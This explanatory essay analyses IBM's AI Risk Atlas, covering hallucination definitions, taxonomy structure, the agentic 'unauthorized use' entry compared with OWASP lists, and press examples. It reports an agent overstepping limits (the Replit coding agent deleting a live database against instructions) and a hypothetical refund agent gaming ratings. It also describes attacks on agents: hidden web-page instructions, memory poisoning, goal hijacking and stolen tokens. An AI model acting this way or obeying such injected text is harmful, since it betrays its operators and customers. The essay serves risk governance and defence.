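| Example | A lawyer cited fake cases from ChatGPT in a court brief |
| Related risks | "Confabulation" (NIST); "overreliance" (OWASP, a software security group) |

IBM's description of hallucination is narrower than it used to be. An earlier version defined it as the "generation of factually inaccurate or untruthful content", which covers the chatbot's invented 90-day returns policy. The current definition compares the output with the model's training data or input, so it may not cover that answer. If the shop never gave the chatbot its policy, nothing in the input contradicts the answer, and the training data may well include other shops that allow 90 days. A chatbot that accurately quotes an outdated policy page also gives a false answer that is faithful to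 its input.

The narrower definition is an improvement for testers, because they can compare an answer with a supplied document far more easily than with the truth. But the customer also loses her refund when the answer matches a source that is wrong, so a company that adopts the entry as written should plan for that case too.

More than half of the entries in the 2024 paper gave some version of the same reason for concern: businesses "might face fines, reputational harms, disruption to operations, and other legal consequences". It was the only concern given for dangerous use, which meant using a model solely to harm people. IBM has since dropped this warning from several entries, including hallucination and toxic output. Little was lost, because a warning that applies to nearly every risk doesn't help readers choose between them, and the shorter text puts more emphasis on the people affected.

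The example is a press report, which IBM includes only for illustration. The related risks point to similar categories in other lists, though the match can be loose. Overreliance, for instance, refers to a person trusting a model too much, which the atlas covers in a separate entry.

The hallucination entry has no field for likelihood, severity, or who should deal with the risk. IBM also stores the entries as machine-readable records, with fields for detectors and recommended actions. These records have no field for the press example, which suggests that the example is mainly for human readers.

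### Where the structure strains

The board's original wording, that risks were "mostly associated with" input or output, fits the categories better than "where the risk originates". People see a hallucination in the output, but it may originate in poor training data or a missing document. Exposing personal information is also an output risk, although the information must have entered earlier. The output category mostly shows where a problem becomes visible, so it helps a company decide where to test more than what to fix.

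The "non-technical" category covers risks that do not fit under the data, the prompts or the output. It includes effects on jobs and the environment, but also "incorrect risk testing", which sounds like a technical failure, so someone looking for a testing problem would be unlikely to start there.

The agentic category overlaps with all the others. IBM's *Function calling hallucination risk for AI* covers an agent that calls the wrong tool or gives it the wrong values, while ordinary hallucination is an output risk. Data bias, over- or under-reliance, and effects on jobs, the environment and human agency also appear both inside and outside the agentic category. The two entries on data bias are hard to tell apart in places. IBM's *Introduce data bias* is about agents that add bias through their actions, but its example concerns biased training data in healthcare. Human agency referred to misinformation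 and manipulation in the 2024 paper, but in the agents paper it refers to people losing the ability to think critically and make their own choices.

Some agentic entries also combine risks that IBM separates elsewhere. *Misaligned actions risk for AI* includes both agents that use deception to reach a goal and people who use agents for unintended purposes. Outside the agentic category, using a model for the wrong purpose has its own entry, "improper usage", under misuse. A company can address improper usage with rules and staff training, but these would do little about a deceptive agent.

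Nine of the 16 dimension names appear under more than one category. Privacy has nine entries spread over training data, inference, output and agentic, so a privacy officer who checks only the output category will find one of them. Robustness is more awkward because it covers attacks such as data poisoning but also hallucination, which needs no attacker and which IBM originally filed under value alignment. Prompt injection and evasion attacks were under robustness in February 2025, but the inference category no longer has a robustness dimension. A security specialist who searches the July 2025 structure for "robustness" will find six entries and miss the 12 under prompt attacks and model-behaviour manipulation.

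Repeated names also lead to counting mistakes. Ríos (2025), in *Mapping key risks in AI development*, gave governance 6.32% of the atlas's risks and societal impact 8.42%, and named prompt attacks as the largest of the four groups he singled out, at 9.47%. His governance figure is six out of 95, which matches the agentic governance entries alone. Adding the seven non-technical governance entries raises the share to 13.7% and makes governance the largest dimension in the atlas. Counting both societal impact groups raises that share to 12.6%. Ríos appears to have counted only one of the two groups that share each name.

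IBM may have accepted the repeated dimension names because stage and subject are both useful ways to group risks. Grouping by stage gives separate lists to the teams that handle training data, prompts and testing, while the dimensions let a specialist, such as a privacy officer, collect related entries from all the lists. The atlas is a grid with stages along one side and subjects along the other, although IBM presents it as a tree. Names can repeat in a grid without causing problems if each keeps the same meaning throughout, so IBM could fix much of the trouble by keeping the dimension names consistent and letting readers filter by them.

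There are also practical reasons for a separate agentic category. The 22 entries came from a separate paper, and IBM could add them without moving the existing ones, which matters to companies that have already recorded assessments against the old structure. A company with no agents can skip the whole category. Some of the risks also did not clearly fit an existing category, because an agent's action, such as paying a refund, is more than output.

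That last reason doesn't apply to the ten agentic entries on governance and societal impact, which would have fit in the non-technical category. IBM also didn't need a separate category to identify the agentic entries, since labels such as "Amplified by agentic AI" already do that. Filing the entries by stage and relying on the label would have kept related risks together. Being able to skip the category will also become less useful as more companies use agents.

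### A free list and a paid product

IBM sells watsonx.governance, software for managing the risks in the atlas. According to IBM's *Expanding on ethical considerations of foundation models*, it contains the atlas's risks and a questionnaire that identifies which of them may apply to a planned use. *Agentic AI* (Dalen, 2025), a slide deck by an IBM business executive, cites the atlas for a count of 50 amplified and new risks from generative AI and advises companies to extend their governance to cover them.

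IBM therefore has some incentive to make the list long and to label much of it new or amplified. That doesn't show that it has padded the atlas, and splitting up the prompt attacks is defensible on technical grounds. The entries are free to read, and *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source system for applying the atlas and other lists to a planned use. But the number of entries doesn't measure how much governance software a buyer needs. The clothes shop could reasonably rule out most of the 95 entries for its refund chatbot, and a spreadsheet might be enough to manage the rest.

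## What "unauthorized use" covers

The entry on unauthorized use in IBM's atlas covers only attackers who take control of an AI agent. It excludes other things the name could suggest, such as an employee pasting contracts into a chatbot her firm hasn't approved, or a developer training a model on novels without the novelists' permission. The boundary affects who has to deal with a problem, because the people who can stop an attacker with a stolen password usually can't stop an agent from ignoring its instructions.

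### IBM's definition

IBM begins the description with a condition: "If attackers can gain access to the AI agent and its components". They can then perform actions, and how much harm these do depends on what the agent is able to do and what information it has access to. The entry gives three examples:

- using personal information that the agent stores to impersonate someone, with intent to deceive
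- manipulating the agent's behaviour by giving it feedback or corrupting its memory
- manipulating the description of the problem, or the goal, so that the agent behaves badly or runs harmful commands

Suppose the clothes shop has turned its chatbot into an agent that issues refunds. The agent stores customers' names, addresses and past orders, so an attacker who gets access to those records could pose as a customer. An attacker who can write to its memory could add a false note that a certain customer gets refunds without returning anything. An attacker who can change its goal could make it refund every order, including those for clothes that customers have kept.

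IBM lists degraded systems, stolen data, exhausted resources and poor performance as reasons for concern, and adds that the attackers' actions may harm other people. Its March 2025 paper on agents included the degradation in the definition and did not mention stolen data under this risk. The online version is tidier because its definition covers what attackers do and leaves most of the consequences to a separate field.

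The entry is in the atlas's agentic category, under robustness. That group also includes attacks on an agent's external resources, the exploitation of mismatched trust, and function-calling hallucination, which needs no attacker. The entry is labelled "Amplified by agentic AI", and IBM gives three reasons in the March 2025 paper: agents can take actions, are more capable, and have a "personalization feature".

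The paper doesn't elaborate on these reasons, but the shop example illustrates how they could work. Someone who takes over the refund agent can make it pay out money, rather than just give false answers like an ordinary chatbot. A more capable agent can complete more steps of a fraud without help. An agent that remembers customers to personalise its service also holds the details an impersonator needs.

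Of the three reasons, personalisation tells us the most about this risk, because IBM mentions it only here but also gives the ability to act as a reason for several other agent risks. Personalisation also depends on how the agent is designed. If the shop's agent looked up one order at a time and kept nothing afterwards, an attacker would find much less information to use in impersonating anyone.

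### Which conditions are necessary

The definition seems to contain four conditions: an actor, a lack of permission, access, and an action through the agent. Some of these are more defensible than others.

Under IBM's wording, the actor has to be an attacker, which excludes accidents. If a software bug puts a customer into somebody else's session and she cancels the wrong order, she has used the agent without permission but hasn't attacked it. The wording also excludes an agent that misbehaves by itself. Restricting the term to attackers is a little artificial for a company choosing safeguards, since the check that keeps an honest customer out of the wrong session would also keep out a thief.

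Permission appears only in the entry's name, but lack of permission has to be a condition, or the entry would cover an owner who gives his own agent harmful orders. It's less clear what the permission is for, but the entry makes sense only if it is for what the attacker does to the agent, whether or not he was allowed to talk to it. The shop invites anyone to chat with its agent, and a chat includes feedback and a description of the customer's problem, so an attacker could attempt two of IBM's three examples with only an ordinary customer's access.

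Access is the vaguest condition. IBM's wording literally requires access to the agent "and" its components, but "or" is the better reading, because an attacker can corrupt the memory with access to the memory alone. It is harder to say how much access counts. If sending a message is enough, every customer qualifies and the condition excludes hardly anyone, but if the attacker must get past a login, the example about feedback no longer fits. A workable middle position is that an attacker has access once they can command or change the agent in a way its operator didn't allow, which makes access and missing permission a single condition.

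Unauthorized use typically involves an action through the agent, but does not require one. The reason for concern describes attackers who make the agent execute actions. However, an impersonator who copied the stored personal details once and never touched the agent again would still have used something the agent held.

A tighter definition would be that someone with a hostile purpose gains and uses power over an agent or its parts that the operator did not grant them. This is not IBM's wording, but it fits all three of IBM's examples and gives clearer answers in difficult cases.

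### Similar entries in the atlas

Three entries with similar names concern the misuse of models, and none requires anyone to take over an agent. IBM's *Improper usage risk for AI* covers using a model for a purpose it was not designed for. An employee with full permissions could do this by mistake, because the definition depends on the model's intended purpose rather than the user's permissions.

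IBM's *Dangerous use risk for AI* covers people who use generative models solely to harm others. One example is Microsoft's warning that state-backed hackers were using OpenAI's models to improve their attacks. The hackers had a hostile purpose, but nothing in the example suggests that they had taken control of somebody else's system.

IBM's *Nonconsensual use risk for AI* also concerns missing permission, but from the person a deepfake imitates. The model's operator may have allowed the user to generate images freely. Both entries would apply if an attacker took voice recordings from a company's agent and used them to clone a customer's voice.

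The entries on attacks are harder to separate from unauthorized use. IBM's *Prompt injection attack risk for AI* covers manipulating a model's prompt to force unexpected output. In its example, a user got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions through an ordinary chat. When the target is an agent, this is close to the unauthorized-use example about manipulating the agent's goal, but prompt injection is a method of attack, while unauthorized use describes what an attacker can do after some method has worked.

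IBM's *Exploit trust mismatch risk for AI* covers attackers using injection to cross a trust boundary, the line where the level of trust in a system changes. This may lead to privilege escalation, where the attacker gains more permissions than the system's owner granted. An ordinary user can become an unauthorized one this way. IBM's *Attack on AI agents’ external resources risk for AI* covers attacks on the tools, databases, services and other agents that an agent relies on. The results can be the same as with unauthorized use, including a changed goal or leaked personal data, but the attacker gets in through these resources.

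| Atlas entry | What it could look like at the shop | Difference from unauthorized use |
|---|---|---|
| Improper usage | A manager has the refund agent write staff appraisals | She has access and means no harm |
| Dangerous use | A customer asks the chatbot for help in hurting someone | He needs only an ordinary chat |
| Nonconsensual use | A prankster makes a fake video of the shop's owner with a public video generator | The missing permission is the owner's, as the person shown |
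| Prompt injection | A customer's message overrides the agent's instructions | This is a method, and may produce nothing worse than an odd reply |
| Attack on external resources | Criminals alter the courier's tracking records, so the agent believes that parcels have come back | They compromise something the agent relies on |
| Exploit trust mismatch | A request from the public chat reaches the payment tool, which treats it as a request from staff | The weakness is that one part of the system trusts another too much |
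| Misaligned actions | The agent refunds late returns because happy customers give it better ratings | Nobody attacks it |

The line between a component and an external resource is particularly unclear. In the March 2025 paper, IBM names tools, memory and datasets as components that work together with agents, but the entry on external resources also lists tools, along with databases. An attack on the shop's payment tool could therefore belong under both entries. One sensible rule would be to call the attack unauthorized use if the shop runs the tool, and an attack on an external resource if a payments company does. The difference affects mitigation, because the shop can repair its own tool but can only disconnect from another company's.

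IBM's own security guidance, *What is AI agent security?*, divides the subject differently, listing memory poisoning, privilege compromise and the spoofing of access controls as separate vulnerabilities. Security testers will find that list more useful because they can design tests for each item. The atlas entry is better suited to a risk officer who wants to record how bad a takeover would be, however the attacker managed it.

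### Four other meanings of the phrase

Companies often use similar words for shadow AI, which TechChannel defines as introducing unapproved AI tools into an environment. The users in that case are approved staff, whereas the atlas entry covers people who use an approved tool without permission. Both meanings can appear in one document. IBM's *AI for business*, an ebook about governance, lists "Unauthorized use" among the risks that agents amplify, and a few pages later it describes alerts for "unauthorized shadow AI deployments". A shop that confused the two might buy software to find unapproved chatbots and wrongly believe that it had protected its refund agent.

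Unauthorized use can also mean a customer breaking a provider's terms of use. The customer has a valid account but uses the model for something the contract forbids, such as fraud. The atlas covers much of this under dangerous use and its other misuse entries. Terms vary between providers, so the same request can be a breach at one company and acceptable at another. IBM's definition doesn't depend on a contract in this way.

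People also use the phrase for stolen or resold access to a model. A thief who takes the key to a company's account with a model provider can run the model at the company's expense or sell the access to others. This would be the same as IBM's case if the key gave the thief control of an agent. With a plain model, the thief gets computing power but can't reach customer records or the payment system unless the company has connected them to the model. If the account holder sold the access willingly, only the provider has a complaint.

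A fourth meaning, from copyright disputes, is training a model on books, pictures or other works without the owner's permission. The February 2025 version of IBM's online atlas places restrictions on acquiring and using data among the training-data risks, outside its agentic category. Here the unauthorized user is the developer, and the use occurs before there is a model to break into. A company that buys its model can still ask about the training data and negotiate over liability.

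### The nearest categories in OWASP's lists

OWASP, the software security group, keeps two top-ten lists that cover much of the same subject. Both apply to the shop's refund agent, but neither has a category called unauthorized use. One is for applications built on large language models, and OWASP (2026) announced its latest edition in September 2026. The other, for agents, dates from December 2025. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security vendor, explains that the application list covers a model as a component inside an application, while the agent list covers a model as an actor with tools, memory and effects on other systems.

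The closest match by name is identity and privilege abuse, third on OWASP's list for agents. But TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as agents that "unintentionally reuse, escalate, or leak inherited credentials or access". This wording describes a failure in how the agent handles its authority and doesn't require an attacker. If the refund agent used a manager's login left over from an earlier task to approve a trainee's request, OWASP's category would apply and IBM's would not. A thief who logs in with a password stolen from an employee's notebook fits IBM's entry well, although the agent hasn't misused or leaked anything.

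OWASP puts IBM's other examples in separate categories. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes "agent goal hijack" as manipulating the language an agent receives to change its goals, which matches IBM's goal example. It describes "memory and context poisoning" as planting false knowledge in an agent's memory or in the documents it consults, which covers part of IBM's memory example. OWASP's division is better for choosing defences, because controlling what an agent may save can protect its memory but won't help against a new goal that arrives in the current chat.

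The most useful comparison may be with excessive agency, now third on the language-model list. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output cause damaging actions, whatever made the model go wrong. Its root causes are too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. In IBM's definition, the harm from unauthorized use depends on largely the same things, namely what the agent can do and what it knows. If the refund agent can pay at most £100 per order, that limits the loss on each order whether the cause is an attacker, an invented policy or an agent that misunderstands its job.

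OWASP has some evidence for ranking this weakness highly. For the 2026 edition, it collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to Invicti, these data determined a quarter of each category's score, and a vote by practitioners determined the rest. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, supported by both the incident data and the vote. Prompt injection stayed first because of the vote; the incident data alone would have dropped it from the top ten. OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents to good defences. That is plausible, but people may also fail to report injections as vulnerabilities, and we can't tell from the count alone which explanation is right.

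The data are a poor guide to how common unauthorized use is, because vulnerability databases mainly record software flaws, and a thief with a valid stolen key doesn't need to exploit one. The language-model list includes stolen credentials under "unbounded consumption", in sixth place, which concerns attackers who run up large computing bills at little cost to themselves. This category fits stolen access to a plain model well, but it covers only a small part of what could happen if the same key controlled an agent with access to a company's bank account.

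### Hard cases

The simplest case seems to be a stolen access token, a digital credential that lets its holder in without a password. IBM's security researchers use the example of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own machine, where it can browse the web, manage files and execute code. IBM warns that a leaked token can quickly give an attacker the operator's full control of an agent. A thief who used such a token to command someone's agent would meet every condition in the definition.

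IBM attaches no press report to its entry, but an event from August 2025 shows the difficulty. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had stolen tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent from the software company Salesloft. Drift's business customers had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, which store sales and customer records. The attackers used the tokens to query Salesforce directly and copy data from hundreds of these accounts over about ten days, without needing to message the chat agent.

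The Drift thefts don't count as unauthorized use if the term requires an action through the agent. They fit the tighter definition, because the attackers used a power the agent held and the amount they could take depended on what each company had allowed Drift to reach. Including them seems right, since an agent's credentials are a large part of what makes it worth attacking, and a thief may find it easier to use them without the agent. However, a detector that reads the agent's conversations would have had nothing to flag. For Salesforce's customers, this was also an attack through an outside supplier, so those customers could reasonably record the thefts under external resources too.

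An employee who exceeds her permissions is harder to classify because she is allowed to use the system. Suppose a support worker may approve refunds of up to £50, but the refund agent uses its own account, which has no limit. She asks the agent to refund £400 to a friend, and it does. She had permission to use the agent but not to make that payment. The agent is what computer security has long called a "confused deputy", a program that uses its greater authority on behalf of someone who has less.

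The answer depends on her intent. If she is stealing, she is an attacker who has gained a power the shop didn't grant her, and the entry applies. If she believed the limit was £500, there was no attack, and none of IBM's misuse entries fits well, since the agent is meant to issue refunds. The shop loses £400 through the same flaw in both cases. According to IBM's March 2025 paper, its consulting practice avoids this problem by always running an agent with the permissions of the person using it. The agent would then have refused her request in either case, and no one would have had to judge her motives.

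An attacker can direct the shop's agent without logging in to the shop's systems, by hiding instructions on a web page the agent reads. The agent might visit a courier's site to check a delivery and find text there that tells it to refund the order. IBM's *Indirect instructions attack risk for AI* covers this method, in which the instructions are embedded in external data such as a website. Because the agent reads the page as part of its normal work, under its own valid account, the shop's access logs would show nothing unusual.

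This is also unauthorized use if "access" means gaining control that the operator didn't grant, because the attacker has that control as soon as the agent follows his instruction. It isn't if access requires entry into the system. The first reading is more consistent with IBM's own example about manipulating the goal, so this case should appear under both entries. The entry on indirect instructions would describe how the attack arrived, and the entry on unauthorized use would describe what the attacker could then make the agent do.

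Invicti points out that an injection written to an agent's persistent memory affects every later session that reads from it. If the shop's agent saves the hidden instruction as a note about refund policy, the attack becomes a case of corrupted memory, as in IBM's second example. Blocking the web page will then no longer fix the problem, because someone also has to find and delete the note.

An agent can exceed its authority without an attacker being involved. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The deletion was unauthorized in the ordinary sense of the word. But no outsider had gained access, and the people who set up the system had given the agent the technical ability to delete the data. Only the user's instruction in a conversation prohibited it.

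IBM's entry on unauthorized use therefore doesn't apply. Its misaligned-actions entry does, since it includes actions that conflict with guidelines and policies. In an article on the security of running agents, IBM describes a similar problem, in which an agent with broad permissions deletes data or starts transactions in the wrong context. IBM attributes this risk to "uncontrolled power" rather than unauthorized access. OWASP's excessive agency category fits at least as well. NHIMG's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* notes that OWASP's list for agents also has a category for "rogue agents".

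Separate entries for theft and for an agent's own errors make it more likely that the right person handles each, because the two require different work afterwards. After a theft, somebody has to cancel keys, find out what the attacker copied and perhaps call the police. After an agent's error, somebody has to work out why it ignored an instruction and whether it would do so again. Someone could still argue for a broader entry that covers any action nobody authorised, because a deleted database does the same damage whether a thief or the agent deletes it, and tighter permissions would reduce both risks.

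### Who has to act

| Case | Unauthorized use in IBM's sense? | Other category that fits | Who can act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses an agent's key or token | Yes | Attack on external resources, if a supplier held the key | Whoever can cancel the key |
| An employee uses the agent to exceed her own limits | Yes, if she is cheating | Exploit trust mismatch | The team that sets the agent's permissions |
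| An agent obeys a hidden instruction on a web page | Partly | Indirect instructions attack | The team that decides what the agent reads and may then do |
| An agent exceeds its authority by itself | No | Misaligned actions | The operator, then the agent's developer |
| Staff use an unapproved AI tool | No | Shadow AI | Management and the IT department |
| A customer breaks the terms of use | No | Dangerous use, if the aim is to hurt people | The provider, which can suspend the account |
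| A thief uses or resells access to a plain model | No | OWASP's unbounded consumption | The account holder and the provider |
| A developer trains on works without permission | No | The atlas's training-data risks | The developer |

A company is most likely to give the work to the wrong team in the shared cases. If the shop records the hidden web instruction only as unauthorized use, the job will probably go to the people who manage logins, who will find that every login was valid. If it records a stolen token only as an attack on the model, the people who test prompts will search the conversations and find nothing. In the Drift case, Salesloft and Salesforce could cancel the tokens, but only the individual customer could decide how much data the chat agent could reach.

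A practical approach is to record how the attacker got in separately from what they could do afterwards. The route determines who fixes the weakness, and the unauthorized-use entry holds the damage estimate. For the shop's agent, that estimate would start with the largest refund it can issue, the number of refunds it could make before anyone noticed, and the number of customers whose details it stores.

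## Press reports as examples of a risk

IBM ends its atlas entries with a notice about press examples. In May 2025, the entry on unauthorized use carried this notice but had no example. Many other entries include an example, usually a paragraph about a leak, a lawsuit or an embarrassing chatbot. Readers are likely to remember the story better than the definition above it, and may draw conclusions that the story can't support.

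### What IBM claims for its examples

The notice also introduces the examples in IBM's white paper of February 2024. IBM says there that the examples come from press coverage, help explain many of the risks, and are "for illustrative purposes only". It adds that many of the events "are either still evolving or have been resolved", and that referring to them can help readers understand the risks and work towards mitigations.

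Almost any event is either still evolving or resolved, so that part of the notice mainly warns readers that an account may be out of date. The notice probably also protects IBM, because several examples repeat accusations against other companies that no court had ruled on.

IBM relies on the examples more heavily elsewhere. Bagehorn and colleagues describe them as public examples "of the risk being manifested", which is a stronger claim than saying they illustrate the risk. IBM's project page lists real-world examples among the sources it used to collect its risks. If IBM added a risk because of a news story, the same story can't also be independent evidence that the risk belongs on the list.

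### What the 30 examples are

The 2024 paper has 30 examples, attached to 28 of its 49 risks. Only eight mainly describe an event in which something went wrong.

| Kind | Number | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 8 | Samsung's leaked code, invented court cases, personal data exposed by ChatGPT, hostile replies from Bing's chatbot |
| Research findings and analyses | 8 | Insecure code written with AI assistants, models that get worse when trained on AI output |
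| Allegations in lawsuits | 4 | The New York Times suing OpenAI and Microsoft over its articles |
| Decisions by authorities or publishers | 4 | Refusals of copyright and patents for AI creations, journals barring ChatGPT as an author |
| Worries reported in the press | 3 | Actors afraid of synthetic performers, fears about elections |
| Company documents | 2 | OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, used twice |
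| Official warnings | 1 | The FBI on explicit deepfakes |

Some of these are borderline. One example, a US ban on robocalls with AI-generated voices, counts here as a decision, but the ban followed real calls that imitated the president to discourage people from voting. Despite the notice, seven of the 30 examples cite no news outlet, only research papers, a think tank, the FBI or OpenAI.

IBM uses two sources to illustrate two risks each. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI declined to describe the model's size, hardware or training data, and IBM cites this for both data transparency and model transparency. IBM also uses a lawsuit against Google, *J.L. v. Alphabet*, to illustrate both personal information in training data and people's right to have their data deleted. One case can reasonably illustrate two risks, but counting it twice would overstate the amount of evidence.

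The 21 risks without an example include data poisoning, copyright infringement, over-reliance and dangerous use. A risk without an example isn't necessarily rare. The paper has no example for environmental impact, although training a large model always uses energy. Journalists mostly report events, so they have fewer occasions to write about continuous energy use.

IBM found press examples for a slightly larger share of the risks it labelled new (14 of 23) than of those it labelled amplified (ten of 18) or traditional (four of eight). Heavy coverage of ChatGPT in 2023 may explain the difference. Agents better fit the expectation that new risks have fewer examples, as IBM's March 2025 paper on them has no section of press examples.

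### From a news story to a safeguard

IBM doesn't set out an argument from its examples to its mitigations. But a reader who sees a story in an entry and decides to adopt a safeguard is relying on four premises:

1. The event happened as reported.
2. It is an instance of the risk that the entry defines.
3. Something similar could happen to the reader's organisation.
4. The mitigations linked to the risk would have prevented the event or limited the harm.

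A press report can be true and alarming without giving a reason to adopt a particular safeguard. The Samsung leak and the invented court cases are two of IBM's better examples, but even they support some of the premises needed to justify a safeguard much more clearly than others.

### Samsung's source code

In the 2024 paper, IBM reported that one Samsung employee had "accidentally leaked" source code to ChatGPT. IBM's online entry, *Confidential data in prompt risk for AI* (2025), describes three disclosures. One employee pasted in confidential code to check it for errors, another asked ChatGPT to optimise some code, and a third shared a meeting recording to turn it into notes.

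The later account supports the main claim that confidential material went to OpenAI, but "accidentally" now looks misleading. The employees shared the material on purpose to get help with their work. A company that believed the first account might warn its staff to be careful instead of giving them a safe tool for checking code, which the later account suggests they need.

The event clearly fits the entry, which only requires that a prompt contain confidential information. It gives weaker support to the entry's two reasons for concern. The first is that someone might unintentionally collect and store the information, and IBM considers it unlikely that Samsung can recall its data. The second is that the model might reveal the information in its output, but IBM doesn't report that ChatGPT repeated Samsung's code to anybody. IBM covers that outcome in a separate entry, *Revealing confidential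 information risk for AI* (2025), which had no example in February 2025. The Samsung case therefore doesn't prove that chatbots pass one customer's secrets to another.

Something similar could happen at most companies, since it takes only an employee with confidential material and access to an outside chatbot. At the clothes shop from the earlier examples, someone could paste in a file of customer complaints and ask for a summary. How serious this is depends partly on the shop's contract with the chatbot's provider, including whether the provider can keep prompts or train on them. IBM adds that companies including Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Walmart restricted their use of ChatGPT. These restrictions are evidence that other large firms took the risk seriously, but not that they had leaks themselves.

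The premise about mitigations is the weakest. IBM's 2024 paper lists general measures without linking them to individual risks, and most would not have helped Samsung. Filtering hateful language out of training data doesn't stop an employee from pasting code into a prompt, and human review of the model's output happens only after the code has left the company.

Samsung's own responses were more relevant. In May 2023 it banned generative AI tools on company devices, and that November it presented its own model, Gauss, which its employees were using. A ban works only if employees obey it, and some may switch to their own phones. An internal tool removes much of the temptation to do so. Neither measure can recover what employees had already sent.

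### The invented court cases

IBM's example of hallucination is a US federal lawsuit over an injury on a flight, in which a lawyer cited fake cases from ChatGPT. When he asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that they were and that he could find them in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. He did not check them himself, and the court sanctioned him.

The facts of this case are unusually well established because a judge investigated them. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*. One lawyer had done the research, and the other had signed the brief without checking the cases. Both kept standing by the fake opinions after the airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find some of the cases. Castel wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance.

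IBM's summary presents the case as an example of hallucination, but the ruling makes it at least as good an example of over-reliance, a risk for which the 2024 paper gave no example. ChatGPT did hallucinate, first when it invented the cases and again when it wrongly confirmed that they were real. But the judge punished the lawyers for how they had used the output and for defending it afterwards. A reader who sees only a hallucination problem may look for a more accurate model without changing how its output is checked.

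The clothes shop faces the same hazard as the law firm when its chatbot invents a 90-day returns policy. The shop may be less likely to notice the error, because a customer who likes the answer has no reason to question it, whereas the opposing side in court has a strong incentive to look up every citation. Courts in several countries have penalised other lawyers for filing invented citations since 2023, so the problem was not limited to one careless firm or one early model.

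Human oversight, one of IBM's general measures, could have prevented this harm, but "keep a human in the loop" is too vague to be a control. The lawyer arguably provided some oversight when he asked whether the cases were real, though he asked the system that had made them up. A specific control would require a second person to open every cited case in a legal database before filing, which would have caught the fakes in an afternoon. IBM also suggests adapting a model to a particular field. That might reduce the number of invented cases, but a single one can be enough to lead to a sanction.

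The two examples differ largely in when the harm could still be prevented. The lawyers had many chances to correct ChatGPT's mistake, so checking the output was a good defence. Samsung's employees gave up control of the information as soon as they sent the prompt, so only measures that took effect before then could have kept it inside the company.

### Examples that don't fit their entries

Some of the other events in the 2024 paper are poor matches for the risks they illustrate. IBM defined "exposing personal information" as a model's output revealing personal data from its training data or a prompt. The example is a ChatGPT failure from March 2023 that let users see the titles of other people's chats and exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card numbers. IBM calls this a bug, and OpenAI traced it to an open-source library in the software around the model. The model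 hadn't generated any of the exposed data, so redacting its training data wouldn't have prevented the leak.

The example for "toxicity" has a similar problem. It concerns a Belgian man who died by suicide after talking for six weeks with a chatbot that, according to the press report, had encouraged him to end his life. IBM defined toxicity as people using a model to produce hateful, abusive or obscene content, and filed it under misuse. Nothing in the account suggests that he misused the chatbot. "Dangerous advice", which had no example, seems a closer fit. It was also his widow who accused the chatbot of causing his death, and IBM's summary doesn't mention her.

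These mismatches are a good reason to include examples, because a vague definition can sound reasonable until somebody tries to apply it to a real event. If an editor can't decide which entry the ChatGPT bug belongs under, the atlas may need an entry for ordinary software failures around a model, or a broader definition of an existing entry. Taxonomy builders could test their definitions by giving several people the same ten news stories and asking each person to pick an entry for each one.

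### Whether it can happen and how often

One well-documented event shows that something can happen, but not how often, because a rate needs a denominator. Samsung had three reported disclosures, but IBM doesn't give the number of prompts Samsung employees sent. The rate would be one in a thousand if they sent 3,000 prompts and one in a million if they sent 3 million. The news story would be the same in both cases, though a sensible company might pay for very different safeguards.

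A few of IBM's examples contain figures, which also need care. According to the 2024 paper, the ChatGPT bug exposed payment details for 1.2% of the service's paying subscribers, but OpenAI's figure covered only subscribers active during a particular nine-hour window. The figure also measures how far one failure spread, not how often such failures occur.

Another example is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of commercial software that classified faces by gender. IBM reports error rates of up to 35% for women with darker skin and no more than 1% for people with lighter skin, but in the study the lower figure applied only to lighter-skinned men. Because the study measured errors across a known number of faces, it is more useful than an anecdote for estimating a rate. But it describes specialised products from 2018, and a company can't assume that a current foundation model has the same error rates.

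News coverage makes frequency even harder to judge, because journalists choose stories partly because they are unusual. Collecting more press reports doesn't remove this bias, which also affects the large incident databases.

### Are the examples worth having?

The strongest reason to include examples is that they make risks clearer. "Confidential information might be included as a part of the prompt" is dry, but the example of the engineer looking for a bug in his code makes it obvious who might do this and why. Examples also get the attention of people who have to approve a budget and will not read 95 definitions.

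Press reports can draw too much attention to the risks they illustrate. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of instances, a habit they called the availability heuristic. The same concern applies to risk atlases, although their experiments were not about them. A committee that has just read about Samsung may put too much effort into chatbot prompts and too little into data poisoning, for which the 2024 paper gives no press example.

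Examples also become outdated. IBM's 2024 paper describes a lawsuit over GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, including a claim that it broke a federal law on displaying copyright information. A judge dismissed that claim later in 2024 and the developers who had sued appealed, but the paper's readers would know only that someone had made the claim. Technical examples become outdated too, since a weakness in a chatbot from early 2023 may no longer exist in the one a company is about to buy.

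On balance, the examples seem worth keeping, mainly because they make definitions easier to understand and test. IBM could avoid much of the harm by stating under each one the date it was last checked and whether the facts are established or alleged. The general notice can't do this because it applies equally to a court's findings and an untested complaint.

Readers should also be able to tell easily when an example is missing. IBM's *Harmful output risk for AI* (2025) has the same notice as the page on unauthorized use, and also lacks a press report. IBM could replace the notice on such pages with a sentence saying that it has not attached an example. Readers would then recognise the gap and might send in a case.

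### Examples as incident records

IBM also stores examples as separate incident records, linked to the risks, in the open-source software built on the atlas. IBM's *Library convenience methods* lists a function that fetches the incidents for a chosen risk, so a company could display them in its own tools. Vejsbjerg and colleagues describe an online demonstration that shows a risk's definition, related risks, controls and benchmarks, but they don't mention incidents.

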